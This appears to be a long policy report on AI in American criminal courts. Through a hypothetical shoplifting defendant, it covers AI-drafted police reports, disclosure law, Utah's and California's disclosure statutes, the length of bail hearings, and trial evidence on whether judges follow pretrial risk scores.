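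A draft made from audio leaves out anything that nobody said aloud. If Daniel Pruitt silently took the tie from his jacket and held it out to the guard, the draft would omit it. Transcription errors can also end up in the draft. If Daniel told the officer in a noisy doorway, "I didn't mean to walk out with it," the software might transcribe "didn't" as "did". An officer at the end of a shift could easily miss the change and sign.

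Theft requires intent, and the prosecutor would now have what looks like a confession. She would be more likely to charge Daniel, and the judge would have even less reason to doubt probable cause. At the bail decision, the prosecutor could argue that the case was strong because Daniel had admitted the theft. His lawyer, who had met him ten minutes earlier, would have only his word against a signed report. Ferguson worries most about misdemeanours and low-level felonies like this one, because the police do little further investigation and the report may be the only official record of what happened.

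Fair and Just Prosecution's *AI Generated Police Reports* (2025), a brief for district attorneys, warns that mistakes in these reports can hurt the prosecution too. Li's *Fair and Just Prosecution Warns AI in Law Enforcement May Breach Constitution* cites an example from the brief in which an officer sees drugs in plain view during a traffic stop, but the AI draft places them in the glove box. A court could then rule a lawful search unlawful.

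Officers may not be able to correct an AI-drafted report from memory. ACLU of Missouri's *AI Generated Police Reports Raise Concerns Around Transparency, Bias* points out that new information can change a person's memory of an event. An officer who reads the software's version before writing anything down may later sincerely testify to the software's mistake. The organisation also fears that a dishonest officer could see from the draft what the camera had missed and leave those details out of the report.

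Nobody in this debate has published a rate of serious errors in AI-generated police reports to compare with the rate in reports that officers write themselves. Aramis Ayala, who heads Fair and Just Prosecution, says AI-generated reports have already included officers who weren't there and attributed actions to the wrong people, but Li's article gives no cases. In a better-documented example from Chicago, federal judge Sara Ellis questioned the credibility of immigration agents after learning that at least one had used ChatGPT to prepare a use-of-force report. She also found that official accounts conflicted with video. According to Police1, an appeals court later vacated her injunction because the dispute had become moot, so the case set no binding rule about AI in police reports.

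### What a defendant can demand

Suppose Daniel's county also uses software that recommends charges. His lawyer would like to know what information the software received, what it recommended and whether the prosecutor changed anything. American law gives her several ways to ask for information, but courts and legislatures designed them for other problems.

**Notice of the charge.** Daniel has a constitutional right to know what the state accuses him of so that he can prepare a defence. The right therefore covers the offence and the basic facts, but not the prosecutor's reasons for choosing that offence. A theft complaint gives him the same notice whether a prosecutor or a machine picked the charge.

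In *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), the U.S. Supreme Court held that prosecutors must give the defence favourable evidence that is material to guilt or punishment. If a charging memo mentions that Daniel was on the phone and forgot the tie, the prosecutor could have to disclose that fact. *AI Across the Criminal Justice System* (MacKenzie, 2026) argues that hiding a tool's error rate or known biases may also violate *Brady*.

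That argument is a good one for a facial recognition match that the state uses to prove who committed a crime, but it is weaker for a charging recommendation, which a jury never sees. Courts generally treat a prosecutor's opinion of a case as outside *Brady* unless it contains favourable facts, and they could easily treat a low score from charging software the same way.

*Brady* also helps very little at a first hearing. It protects the fairness of the trial, and courts usually apply it afterwards by asking whether the undisclosed evidence could have changed the result. In *United States v. Ruiz* (2002), the Court held that, before a defendant pleads guilty, prosecutors need not disclose evidence that merely undermines a witness's credibility. Proof that software wrote the officer's narrative would often do only that. If Daniel pleads guilty early to get out of jail, he may never learn about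 it.

The American Bar Association's Model Rule 3.8 also requires prosecutors to disclose evidence favourable to the accused in good time. MacKenzie reads the rule as covering the methods and limitations of AI tools used in investigations. But a prosecutor who breaks a professional rule usually faces discipline, which wouldn't get Daniel the memo.

Federal rules exempt from disclosure most internal documents that prosecutors make while preparing a case, and states have similar protections for what lawyers call work product. These protections are meant to let lawyers think on paper without their opponents reading it. They would probably cover a memo that a prosecutor asked software to write. Her prompt has a stronger claim to protection because it shows what she was thinking about.

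A defence lawyer could reply that if the software picked the charge before any lawyer had opened the file, there were no lawyer's thoughts to protect. But to make that argument, she would need to know how the prosecutor's office works, which is what she is trying to find out. The protection also doesn't cover the underlying facts, so the office can't withhold body-camera video by having software summarise it.

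**Selective prosecution.** If Daniel is Black and his lawyer suspects that the software recommends charges more often for Black people, *United States v. Armstrong* (1996) makes it hard for her to get the government's records. The defendants in that case were Black and faced federal crack cocaine charges in Los Angeles. They offered evidence that the accused was Black in all 24 such cases that the public defender's office closed in 1991. The Supreme Court held that this didn't entitle them to see the government's records. They first needed some evidence that prosecutors could have charged similar people of another race and had not done so.

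Charging software could make that comparison much easier. An office that runs every arrest through one system may have a record of everyone it considered, including people it let go. But the office holds that record, and under *Armstrong* the defence needs evidence of the comparison before it can ask for it. Daniel's lawyer could hire an expert to test the software by changing the names in police reports, as the researchers did with ChatGPT's charging memos. That might reveal bias, but the suspects would be invented, and *Armstrong* requires evidence about real ones. California's Racial Justice Act requires less, since a defendant can obtain relevant records by showing good cause.

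A selective prosecution claim depends on discrimination, so it doesn't help the accused if the software is equally harsh to everyone. For example, it couldn't be used against a system that recommended theft charges for every teenager who forgot to pay for something.

In *State v. Loomis*, the best-known American ruling on a secret algorithm, the defendant knew more than Daniel would. Eric Loomis could see his COMPAS score and check the answers and criminal record behind it. He couldn't see how the formula weighed them, because the company treated it as a trade secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court decided that what he could check was enough for due process, as long as the warnings to sentencing judges mentioned that the formula was secret.

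Daniel's lawyer could draw on *Loomis* to contest his risk assessment score, which the judge does see, although courts outside Wisconsin needn't follow it. She could at least ask to check whether the score counted the missed traffic date correctly. She could ask for more in Idaho, where, according to MacKenzie, a 2019 law requires disclosure of the logic and data behind such tools and stops vendors from claiming trade secrecy. Neither *Loomis* nor the Idaho law covers software that advises a prosecutor.

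The rules that keep unreliable science out of trials have the same gap. MacKenzie distinguishes AI that gives investigators a lead from AI whose output a party offers as proof, and only the second has to pass a court's tests of reliability. A charging recommendation is never offered as evidence, so it shapes the whole case without having to pass those tests.

So Daniel has no dependable way to get the recommendation. *Brady* comes closest because it can entitle him to favourable facts in the memo, though probably too late for the first hearing. His lawyer could get the software's records under *Armstrong*, but only if the lawyer already has strong evidence of discrimination.

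### What Utah and California require

Legislators have done more about AI-written police reports. Utah was the first state to regulate them and California the second, according to FlaglerLive's *AI-Written Police Reports Raise Concerns* (May 2026). The table compares the Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) with the California Legislature's *Penal Code section 13663*.

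| | Utah | California |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | May 7, 2025 | January 1, 2026 |
| Label on the report | A disclaimer that it contains AI-generated content | A set sentence that AI wrote it "either fully or in part", and the name of every program |
| What the officer certifies | Having read and reviewed it for accuracy | Having reviewed it, and that the facts are true and correct |
| First AI draft | No duty to keep it | The agency keeps it as long as the final report |
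| Record of how the police used AI | None required | Who used the AI, and any recordings it drew on |
| Duty to notify the accused | None stated | None stated |

The labels alone wouldn't have helped Fenzel much. He couldn't tell whether AI had written the allegations "in whole or in part", and the set wording of California's label doesn't answer that question.

California's other requirements could answer it. The digital rights group EFF supported the law partly because a judge or defence lawyer could compare the first draft with the final report and see which words the officer had added. If Daniel's supposed confession was in the draft and the officer didn't change it, the comparison would show that the software wrote it. His lawyer could then check the record of which video the software used, find the recording and hear what he said. The California Public Defenders Association sponsored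 the bill, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. The association's director, Kate Chatfield, said in a California Senate press release that police narratives too often "become the default truth".

Keeping the draft may require changing the software. According to a description of Draft One quoted by EFF, the text disappears once the officer moves it to the department's records system and closes the browser tab. A California department that used it that way would break the law unless it saved the first draft separately.

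The bigger weakness is timing. The label is on the report, so the prosecutor and judge can learn about the AI immediately, and Daniel's lawyer learns when she gets the report. But neither law makes the police send her the draft or the record of recordings. She would have to ask, and California's ordinary deadline for prosecutors to hand over evidence is 30 days before trial. By then, a defendant who couldn't get released might have spent months in jail.

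California also provides that an AI draft is not an officer's statement. This is fair to officers, who shouldn't have to answer for a sentence they deleted. But it may weaken the defence's claim to see the draft, because a prosecutor could argue that the duty to hand over witnesses' statements doesn't cover it.

Neither law specifies what judges should do with a report that lacks a required label. In Utah, an officer who breaks the department's AI policy may face discipline, but that doesn't help the person in custody. The laws also don't seem to cover a prosecutor's charging memo. California's applies to software that drafts police narratives, while Utah's is broader but still concerns law enforcement agencies' records.

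Utah senators tried to strengthen the state's law in 2026. One version of the bill would have required each agency to state in its policy whether officers could bypass a setting in the software. The Senate passed the bill 28 to 0, but it died in the House on March 6 (FastDemocracy, *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments*, 2026). The Policing Project has drafted a model disclosure law that other states could adopt. Its *Police Disclosure of AI* argues that prosecutors and defence lawyers can expose an unreliable tool only if they know that the police used it.

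### Does the prosecutor's signature settle the matter?

A prosecutor could object that the defence isn't entitled to know how she drafted a charge. She signed it, so she is responsible for it. Prosecutors' offices have always used templates, interns and paralegals, and defendants aren't told who wrote the first version. If the charge is wrong, the defence can show that the evidence doesn't support it.

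David Wallace, a chief assistant prosecutor in Michigan, writes in *Hardwiring Justice* (2026) that there is "no ethical safe harbor in automation" and that a prosecutor can't excuse a mistake by blaming the system. He also thinks prosecutors must be ready to explain AI's influence on a charging decision to their supervisors, to courts and, "where required", to the defence. At present, the law seldom requires prosecutors to give the defence this explanation.

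The objection is right that if a prosecutor has read Daniel's file and decided to charge him with theft, it makes no difference to him whether software or a paralegal typed the complaint. But it is wrong if her signature is supposed to prove that she read the file. Nevada County prosecutors signed briefs that contained invented cases. Eric Atstupenas, the lawyer for the Massachusetts police chiefs, tells police agencies to be ready to prove how a report was produced, who wrote it and whether anyone reviewed it.

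Prosecutors themselves have not always accepted a police officer's signature as a sufficient check on AI-written reports. In 2024 the office that prosecutes cases in the Seattle area told police not to write reports with AI for the time being, even though an officer would have signed them. Its chief deputy, Daniel Clark, wrote that the technology was "one we are not ready to accept", as EFF (2024) reported.

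It makes sense to be stricter with officers than with prosecutors, because an officer is a witness whose report is supposed to record what they saw and heard. If software supplied some of it, the defence needs to know which parts. A prosecutor's complaint is an accusation that the state still has to prove with other evidence.

But a charge also reflects a judgment that this person deserves prosecution, and a trial doesn't test that judgment. A jury can acquit Daniel if it believes he forgot the tie, but it won't be asked whether a sensible prosecutor would have dropped the case on the first day. If the prosecutor approved the software's recommendation without learning about the phone call, Daniel's best chance is for his lawyer to tell her about it quickly. If the prosecution disclosed that she had relied on an AI summary and provided a copy, his lawyer could see what was missing.

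Offices could provide that without giving the defence every draft and prompt. But if Daniel's lawyer could have only one thing before the hearing, she should ask for the body-camera recording. She could use it to prove that he said "didn't", whoever wrote the report, while a label would only alert her that the report might be wrong.

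## What a judge can do in a hearing of a few minutes

If Daniel Pruitt's lawyer got the body-camera recording in time and found the 40 seconds in which Pruitt explains the phone call, playing that clip would take up most of the hearing in some American courtrooms. KGOU's *Justice in less than a minute* (2026) describes a May morning in Oklahoma County when Judge Thomas Riesen had 60 cases to hear by video. Most took about a minute, and some took only 20 seconds. Detention officers carried a tablet around the jail, and one passed it to a detainee through the food slot in a cell door.

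Riesen hears about 320 cases a week and has to finish by 1:30 p.m., when another judge needs the courtroom. That leaves no time for individual questions, so he relies heavily on the county's bond schedule, a list of standard bail amounts for most charges. He doesn't think the speed is a problem. "If somebody thought they weren't getting due process, we'd hear about it," he told reporters. But detainees had no chance to speak to a public defender before the hearing, and one defender said she often couldn't hear them on the courtroom's small screen.

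### What the judge has to get through

The rules vary by state, but a judge who does everything at the first hearing has about six tasks.

| Task | What the judge must read or hear |
|---|---|
| Identify the person and find an interpreter if necessary | A name, and whether the person follows English |
| Explain the charge and the right to remain silent | The complaint, and some sign that the person has understood it |
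| Decide whether to appoint a public defender | Income, work, and any plan to hire a lawyer |
| Find probable cause, unless a judge or grand jury already has | The officer's account, compared with each element of the offence |
| Release or detain, and on what terms | Criminal record, missed court dates, any risk score, home, job, family, ability to pay, and both sides' arguments |
| Announce the decision and the next date | Nothing new, but the judge has to explain the terms |

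The release decision takes the longest to make properly, because much of what matters, such as why Daniel missed his court date, isn't in the file.

A hearing officer in a hurry can miss the correct answer to even a simple question. In a recorded hearing in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston, a woman told the hearing officer that she had no place to stay. When she learned that having one would have allowed her to go home without paying, she tried to explain that she had misunderstood him and did have a place to stay. He cut her off and confirmed a bail amount that she clearly couldn't pay.

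*ODonnell v. Harris County* (2017), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas in a class action about misdemeanour bail, describes hearing officers who usually spent one to two minutes on a whole case. They received a report from county staff, who had typically interviewed the person for 15 to 20 minutes about their home, job and record, then tried to check the answers by calling references.

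### How long hearings last

Measurements exist for only a few places, and observers took them in different ways.

| Place and date | Method | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago, 2016 | A reporter timed 276 hearings | Average of 166 seconds with a private lawyer, 22 seconds with a public defender |
| Harris County, ruling of April 2017 | A court reviewed 121 recordings | 26 under a minute, 98 no longer than two and a half minutes |
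| Four Illinois counties, June and July 2022 | Researchers watched 148 hearings by video | Medians of 3 to 5.5 minutes |
| Oklahoma County, May 2026 | Reporters watched hearings on a 60-case docket | Mostly about a minute |

The Chicago figures come from The American Prospect (2017). People who hire lawyers may face more complicated charges, which could explain some of the large gap between private lawyers and public defenders. Over four visits to one judge's courtroom, the reporter recorded an average of 25 seconds for people with public defenders. The judge told him that defendants "do not get mere seconds" in front of her.

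The Harris County recordings may not be a fair sample, because the plaintiffs' lawyers supplied them. The Illinois figures come from *Estimating the Impact of the Pretrial Fairness Act*, by Stemen and colleagues, which reports a median of four minutes in Chicago, much longer than the reporter's figure of 22 seconds six years earlier. Practice may have changed, or the reporter may have counted only a defendant's time before the judge while the researchers timed the whole case.

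With so little time, officials tend to accept whatever figure is already in front of them. Harris County prosecutors put a bail amount from the county's schedule on each charging document. Hearing officers left it unchanged in about 89 percent of misdemeanour cases according to the count the court trusted, or 81 percent according to the county's own expert. They didn't write out their reasons, apart from occasional notes such as "Safety". Officials would tend to accept a charge or bail amount recommended by software in the same way if it appeared on the same form. But the same hearing officers rejected about two-thirds of the pretrial staff's recommendations to release someone without payment.

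The trial court ordered the county to change its system. On appeal, Clement (2018), in *ODonnell v. Harris County*, agreed that the plaintiffs would probably prove violations of due process and equal protection, but found some of the required procedures too onerous. The county settled in 2019. Most people accused of misdemeanours there now go home without paying cash bail, about 28,000 a year according to a lawyer who defended the settlement. The ODonnell Monitor (2026) reports that those who still need a bail hearing have a defence lawyer, and that judges must apply stricter requirements. Holding fewer hearings therefore helped make room for these improvements.

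On October 5, 2026, a federal judge refused a request from the Texas attorney general and four county judges to end the settlement, according to KSAT's *Harris County’s cashless bail policy for misdemeanors upheld* (2026). The four county judges objected that the settlement treats almost all misdemeanours alike, even when the conduct is serious or the person has a long record. The federal judge ruled that they had waited too long. In 2023 an appeals court had overturned parts of the earlier *ODonnell* decision because, it held, federal courts should mostly stay out of pending state prosecutions. The 2023 ruling would make it harder for people in other Texas counties to win the same changes in federal court.

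### What changed in Illinois

Illinois provides the best evidence on what makes hearings longer. Its Pretrial Fairness Act abolished cash bail on September 18, 2023. Judges must release people, with or without conditions, unless a prosecutor asks for detention and the judge finds it necessary. The Act also limits which offences qualify for detention and requires judges to explain detention orders in writing.

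The researchers had watched the 2022 hearings for comparison. In Chicago, the judge asked the defendant's name, appointed a public defender if necessary, read the charges and had a court officer read out the risk scores. The prosecutor then described the alleged crime and the person's record. The defence lawyer responded by mentioning the defendant's family ties or job, and the judge usually set bail. In the 54 Chicago cases, no public defender mentioned the strength of the evidence. If Daniel's case had been one of them, the judge might have heard about his job interview but not about the phone call.

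Stemen and Griffin report in *Some Observations* that observers watched 1,008 hearings in eight counties, including the original four, between the Act's first day and December 2023. In the original four, hearings at which the prosecutor sought detention had median lengths of 10 to 30 minutes, and some contested ones took almost an hour. Stemen and Griffin put the usual length before the Act at four to six minutes, although the earlier report gives three minutes for McLean County.

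Judges also explained their decisions more often. In 2022 they gave no reason for 49 to 88 percent of their decisions, depending on the county. After the Act, they rarely left a decision unexplained, and never did so when detention was at issue. In Cook County, prosecutors and defence lawyers more often argued about the same facts, whereas previously each had talked about different things.

The median for all hearings in the four counties was still only four to seven minutes, because in many cases the judge only had to choose conditions of release. Daniel would probably have had one of these short hearings and gone home, since a $60 theft is unlikely to qualify for detention.

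Comparing four minutes with 10 or 30 exaggerates the change in one respect. The long hearings involved people whom prosecutors wanted to keep in jail, and such cases took longer under the old law too. In the 2022 sample, the six cases in which prosecutors asked the judge to deny bail took a median of 13 minutes. Griffin, Ward and colleagues, in *Doing Without Cash Bail in Illinois*, found that detention hearings in Cook County averaged just over 22 minutes in the Act's first month. But under the old law a judge could also keep someone in jail by setting bail the person couldn't pay, and that could happen in an ordinary four-minute hearing, so the comparison doesn't exaggerate the change for those cases.

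The study has other limits. The 2022 sample came from only three or four days in each county, and researchers watched those hearings by video but attended the later ones in person. Cook County supplied 78 percent of the later hearings. The study could not compare the results with counties that kept the old law, because the whole state changed at once. Cook County also set up a separate courtroom for detention hearings, which may have helped as much as the Act's text. The later hearings took place in the law's first months, and Griffin and colleagues warn that routine might shorten hearings again.

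Even so, the detention hearings got longer just after the law changed, and nothing in the researchers' accounts suggests that AI played any part. The Act made judges decide openly whether to jail someone, and it ruled out jail for many people, which left more time for the rest. Software might also save time, but a court doesn't have to wait for it before giving people longer hearings.

Longer hearings didn't always favour the accused. In three days in Cook County's detention courtroom, judges granted 14 of 19 requests to detain. Court-watchers later found that judges sided with prosecutors seeking detention in 70.3 percent of gun possession cases, although nearly a third of such cases end in dismissal or acquittal, according to WTTW's *Cook County Judges Often Detain Pretrial Defendants Deemed a Low Risk* (2026). By contrast, New Jersey judges refused 223 of 506 requests in the first month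 of a similar reform in 2017. Longer hearings also seldom produced new evidence. Illinois prosecutors almost always summarised the police findings and called no witnesses, so a fact missing from the police report could still be missing after half an hour of argument.

Telling judges to consider more is not enough. Oklahoma's highest criminal court has held that detainees have a right to individual bail hearings, yet Riesen says he only "sometimes" asks what people can afford. A 2021 ruling required California judges to consider ability to pay, but Sujung Kim, who manages research at San Francisco's public defender's office, says they ignored it. In April 2026 the state's Supreme Court ruled that bail must be reasonably attainable. Davis Vanguard's *SF Public Defender Interns Launch Court Watch Study to Monitor Compliance* (2026) reports that Kim's office has sent interns into courtrooms to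 see whether judges comply. The office represents the people who want to be released, so it isn't a neutral observer. But its doubt is reasonable, because judges now have another question to ask and the ruling gives them no extra time.

### Sixty cases in three hours

Suppose Daniel's judge has three hours for 60 cases, or three minutes each. Calling the case, explaining the charge and rights, arranging a lawyer and setting the next date take 90 seconds. That leaves 90 seconds to decide whether there is probable cause and whether to release the defendant.

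Each police report is 1,500 words long. At 250 words a minute, the judge would need six minutes to read one, twice the length of the hearing, and six hours to read all 60. If the judge spent the 90 seconds available reading Daniel's report, they would finish a quarter of it and have to rule without hearing from anybody.

Suppose AI reduces each report to 150 words. The judge can read that in 36 seconds, which leaves 54 seconds for the lawyers and the decision. Or the judge could read all 60 summaries in 36 minutes before court starts and spend the full 90 seconds of each hearing listening. That would be a real improvement, especially when many of the arrests happened overnight and nobody could have read the full reports by morning.

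But the judge's summary is only a tenth as long as the full report. Like the prosecutor's summary, it could be accurate and still omit Daniel's explanation, even if this time the officer had written it down. The judge would need six minutes to read the full report and find it. If the judge did this for just one report in ten during the session, the time left for each case would fall from 54 seconds to an average of 18.

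AI summaries are best compared with what judges use now, which is often already a summary. In a court filing against Harris County, Civil Rights Corps (2021) said that hearing officers found probable cause based on an unsworn summary that a prosecutor read aloud from the prosecutors' intake system. The group represented people suing the county, but its description shows that an AI summary might not have to be very good to be an improvement. Software that always included what the accused told the police could produce a better summary than a prosecutor who selects facts quickly.

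The number of cases matters more than the summary. If faster charging raised the judge's caseload by a third, to 80, each case would get two minutes and 15 seconds. If prosecutors instead used the time they saved to drop 20 weak cases before court, each of the remaining 40 would get four and a half minutes. The last column of the table assumes the judge reads the summary during the hearing.

| Cases in three hours | Time for each | Left after the formalities | Left after a 150-word summary |
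|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 4 min 30 s | 3 min | 2 min 24 s |
| 60 | 3 min | 1 min 30 s | 54 s |
| 80 | 2 min 15 s | 45 s | 9 s |

With 80 cases, the judge has nine seconds to hear from both lawyers and decide whether to jail Daniel. The court would need a fourth hour to give everyone three minutes again, and in a courthouse like Riesen's another judge may be waiting for the room. The increase of a third is invented, and prosecutors might not use faster software to charge more people. But a court that buys software to save its judges time should also find out how the prosecutor's office plans to use the time it saves.

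### A hearing ten minutes after the charge

Automatic scheduling raises a separate problem, because the time before a hearing can matter more than its length. Daniel's lawyer may need only three minutes if she arrives with the clip and proof of his interview, but even half an hour may not help much if she has only just met him.

If software booked the hearing within minutes of the charge, the court's staff would have no time to confirm Daniel's address, and his lawyer would have no time to talk to him privately. Without that conversation, Daniel might be eager to explain and hurt his case by telling the judge that he noticed the tie just before he reached the doors. In Texas hearings that the ACLU of Texas observed, people made statements that could harm their criminal case 29 percent of the time.

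Harris County's old system shows how a deadline meant to speed things up can be met without anyone considering release. Texas law required the release of people arrested for misdemeanours without a warrant if no magistrate found probable cause within 24 hours. When the county jail was too full to bring people to a hearing in time, hearing officers met the deadline with "paper hearings". They found probable cause from the police report alone, without the defendant or the staff's interview notes. They didn't consider release, so the person stayed in jail. The recordings of these hearings last 20 to 28 seconds.

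Holding hearings more often didn't necessarily make each one longer. Harris County held them every two hours, day and night, with as many as 45 people in a session. A court that used software to spread its cases over the day could give each person more time, but it would have to decide to do so.

Delay also does harm, mostly to people in jail. In Harris County, those who couldn't pay often waited days for a judge to review their bail. As Clement describes, prosecutors then offered them plea deals for time already served, and they were under great pressure to accept because refusing meant staying in jail for days or weeks more. A quick hearing would have spared some of them that choice. In Oklahoma County, people who can't pay still wait up to two days to see a judge, and longer over a weekend.

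A San Francisco case shows how hard it can be for a judge to be both quick and careful. *Court Continues Bail Hearing in Fentanyl Case* (Dzikaras, Grant and colleagues, 2026) reports that on July 1, 2026, Judge Kenneth Wine postponed a bail hearing for a week, saying he had "just got this case ten minutes ago". A pretrial programme had also asked for a week to arrange a place in treatment. The judge was right not to rule on a file he hadn't read, but the accused stayed in jail for another week, although the prosecutor and the public defender agreed that he could be released under conditions.

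Courts can reduce this conflict by treating release and detention differently. A judge can release Daniel ten minutes after the charge, because Daniel loses little if his lawyer is unprepared. If the judge is inclined to detain him, the lawyer should first get time to prepare, with a strict limit on the delay. Similarly, when a prosecutor in Illinois seeks detention, a separate hearing follows within 24 to 48 hours of the first appearance. In Tulsa County, Oklahoma, a federal judge has ruled that people the county wants to detain must get individual hearings, which should take place within 48 hours of arrest. The county is appealing.

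Daniel would still spend those extra hours in jail and might miss his interview, so he should decide whether to wait, on his lawyer's advice. The lawyer would need less time if the scheduling system sent her the report and the recording when it booked the courtroom.

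## Do judges correct machine advice or follow it?

*Man and machine*, a research review by Arthur Dyevre and Ahmad Shahvaroughi, concludes that risk-scoring tools have so far had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions. That is much less influence than one might expect the score in Daniel Pruitt's file to have if the judge has less than a minute left to decide whether he goes home.

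They separate three questions that people often confuse: how well a tool predicts what defendants will do, whether it predicts better than judges, and whether judges decide better once they have it. A tool could predict better than every judge in Daniel's county and still not change any decisions if the judges ignored it.

The tools predict better than chance, though not by a wide margin. One measure of their accuracy, the AUC, is how often a tool gives a higher score to a released defendant who later got into trouble than to one who didn't. Research on six pretrial tools puts this rate between 64 and 73 percent, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss and 100 percent for a perfect tool.

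Comparisons of algorithms with judges give mixed results. In a 2018 study that the review describes, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues found that judges released people with a predicted risk of 75 percent almost as often as people with a predicted risk of 48 percent. Judges seemed to give too much weight to the current charge, so they were lenient with high-risk people accused of minor offenses and strict with low-risk people accused of serious ones. In simulations, following the researchers' model could have cut crime (mostly missed court dates) by up to 24.7 percent, or jailing by up to 41.9 percent. But the researchers trained an advanced model for the purpose, while most tools in real courts use older and simpler statistics.

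The third question matters most for Daniel, because a judge will still make the decision. Two randomised trials have tested it.

### The Dane County trial

Both trials used the Public Safety Assessment, a tool that dozens of American jurisdictions give to judges. It uses a person's age and criminal history, including missed court dates, but not race or gender. It produces one score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court, another for the risk of a new arrest, and a warning flag for violence. A local formula turns these results into a recommendation, which the judge can ignore.

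The trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, assigned cases over 30 months between 2017 and 2019. Whether the judge saw the score depended on the order in which cases entered the system, so the assignment was essentially random, according to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), the team's first analysis. At the first hearing, the judge chose between cash bail and a "signature bond", which lets people go home on a promise to return.

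Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 of these cases. The judge's decision matched the tool's recommendation about 76 percent of the time when the judge saw it and 70 percent of the time when the judge did not. Seeing the recommendation increased agreement by only 5.6 percentage points, so most of the matches are not evidence that the judge was following the tool.

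The tool's advice also didn't make the judge's decisions more accurate. The researchers found no statistically significant change in either of two kinds of error: releasing someone who then missed court or faced a new arrest, and imposing cash bail on someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it. They looked for signs that the judge was good at spotting when the tool was wrong, but found none.

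This was an interim analysis of about 40 percent of the cases in the trial, so the final results could differ. The trial may also understate the score's influence, because a judge who sees scores in half of the cases may start to think the same way about the other half. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) used the Dane County data to simulate additional judges and see how automation bias and the way a trial assigns cases could change the measured effect. The simulation can't show how the real judge behaved, but it is a reason not to rely too heavily on one court.

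### What would the detained person have done?

The second kind of error is hard to count. If the judge keeps Daniel in jail, nobody will learn whether he would have come to court if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. They can't assume that he would have behaved like released people with the same score, because the judge may have released those people for a reason the data don't include, such as a reliable relative at the hearing.

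Random assignment solves part of the problem. Suppose judges handle 1,000 cases without the score and 1,000 with it, and release 750 people without cash bail each time. Of the people released, 600 in the first group and 620 in the second are not arrested again. Because the cases were assigned at random, each group should contain about the same number of people who would not be arrested again if released. The judges with the score released 20 more of these people, so they must have imposed cash bail on about 20 fewer. Researchers can therefore tell that the score reduced the number of people who got cash bail unnecessarily, though they still don't know the number itself.

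The same method can't show exactly how well a machine would decide alone, because no group in the trial had its cases decided that way. When the tool recommended release and the judge imposed cash bail, nobody knows what would have happened if the judge had followed the recommendation. Ben-Michael and colleagues could therefore only calculate a range of possible results, but it was narrow enough to show that always following the tool would have put cash bail on more people who didn't need it.

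The researchers repeated the exercise with Llama 3, a language model, which was also harsher than the judge. This result is now mainly of historical interest, because the model is old and they gave it only the facts that go into the risk score, without a police report or any arguments.

Which system is better also depends on how much weight each kind of error gets. For missed court dates, the judge alone did better than the tool alone if unnecessary cash bail counted as at least 1.63 times as bad as wrongly releasing someone. For violent crime, the judge did better even if unnecessary bail counted as only about a third as bad. A court has to choose these weights itself, since data can't determine them.

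The outcomes are also imperfect measures. Many crimes never lead to an arrest, and police make more arrests for the same behaviour in neighbourhoods where there are more of them. Missed court dates are easier to record reliably. In some courts a judge may properly consider things besides risk, so a decision that looks like a bad prediction may have been made for other reasons.

### Utah, where judges decided on paper

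The newer trial is closer to the kind of quick review that worries critics. Judges in four Utah counties made the first decision about release without a hearing, while also checking for probable cause. They read the charges and the officer's sworn statement, usually a paragraph or two, in an online system, and could also search for the person's criminal record. Neither the accused nor any lawyer said anything. In a random subset of cases, the file included the Public Safety Assessment.

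*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) covers 9,855 first arrests from this trial. The table compares them with cases from the Dane County trial, using percentages calculated for this report from both trials' case counts and shares.

| | Dane County | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| How the judge decided | At a hearing | On paper |
| Tool recommended release without cash bail | About 64% | About 65% |
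| Judge released without cash bail, score hidden | 75% | 18% |
| Judge released without cash bail, score shown | 74% | 24% |
| Judge agreed with the tool, score hidden | 70% | 42% |
| Judge agreed with the tool, score shown | 76% | 48% |

The tool recommended release about equally often in Wisconsin and Utah. The Wisconsin judge was more lenient than the tool, while the Utah judges were much harsher and imposed cash bail on most of the people the tool would have released. Still, seeing the score increased judges' agreement with the tool by about six points in both trials.

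In Utah this spared more people cash bail. Judges imposed it against the tool's advice in 46.1 percent of all cases, down from 52.7 percent. In the trial's combined figures, about 16 percent of people in the group without the score and 17 percent in the group with it were arrested again within two years, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The result is more encouraging than Dane County's for people who want courts to use such scores, but Arnold Ventures, the foundation that paid for the tool's development, also partly funded the study.

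These figures cannot prove that the Utah judges were right to overrule the tool. When judges decided without the score, 9.8 percent of the people whom both the judge and the tool favoured releasing had a new arrest, compared with 14 percent of those who got cash bail although the tool favoured release. The judges may have noticed something worrying in the officer's statement, or cash bail itself may have led to more arrests by keeping people in jail until they lost their jobs.

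Imai and colleagues sort defendants into four types by how cash bail would affect them. Some would stay out of trouble with or without it, and some would get into trouble either way. A third group would commit a new offence only if released without cash bail, and a fourth only if cash bail were imposed. An ordinary risk score predicts only what happens after release, so a judge can't tell from it whether cash bail would help, and two people with the same score could need opposite decisions.

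Nobody can tell for certain which type Daniel is, because he can't be both released and given cash bail. The researchers instead estimated averages, assuming they had seen everything the judges saw. This is unusually plausible in Utah because the researchers obtained the files the judges worked from. They found that the more harm one thinks cash bail does, the stronger the case for showing judges the score. With other weightings of the harms, the results were unclear or favoured judges deciding without the score.

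### How a judge can overrule a score and still be influenced by it

Brian MacKenzie, a retired judge, warns in his series on AI in the courts that a number can "anchor" a judge by pulling the judge's own estimate towards it, and that a label such as "high risk" can narrow attention. Many experiments with judges and other legal experts support the general point. One tested whether dice, which have nothing to do with a case, could affect experts' sentencing decisions.

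This can be true even though judges in the trials often rejected the tool's advice, because a judge can reject a recommendation and still move towards it. Suppose a judge would have set Daniel's bail at $500, sees a suggestion of $5,000 and settles on $2,000. A researcher counting overrides would record one, even though the suggestion quadrupled Daniel's bail.

In Dane County, the judge rejected almost half of the tool's recommendations for cash bail, but some people still got cash bail because the judge saw the recommendation. When the tool recommended cash bail, the judge imposed it in 52 percent of cases when he or she could see the recommendation and in 43 percent when he or she couldn't.

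Neither effect shows whether the decisions got better, because anchoring can move a judge towards the right answer, and a judge can override a good recommendation out of prejudice. To evaluate an override, researchers again need to know what would have happened if the judge had followed the recommendation.

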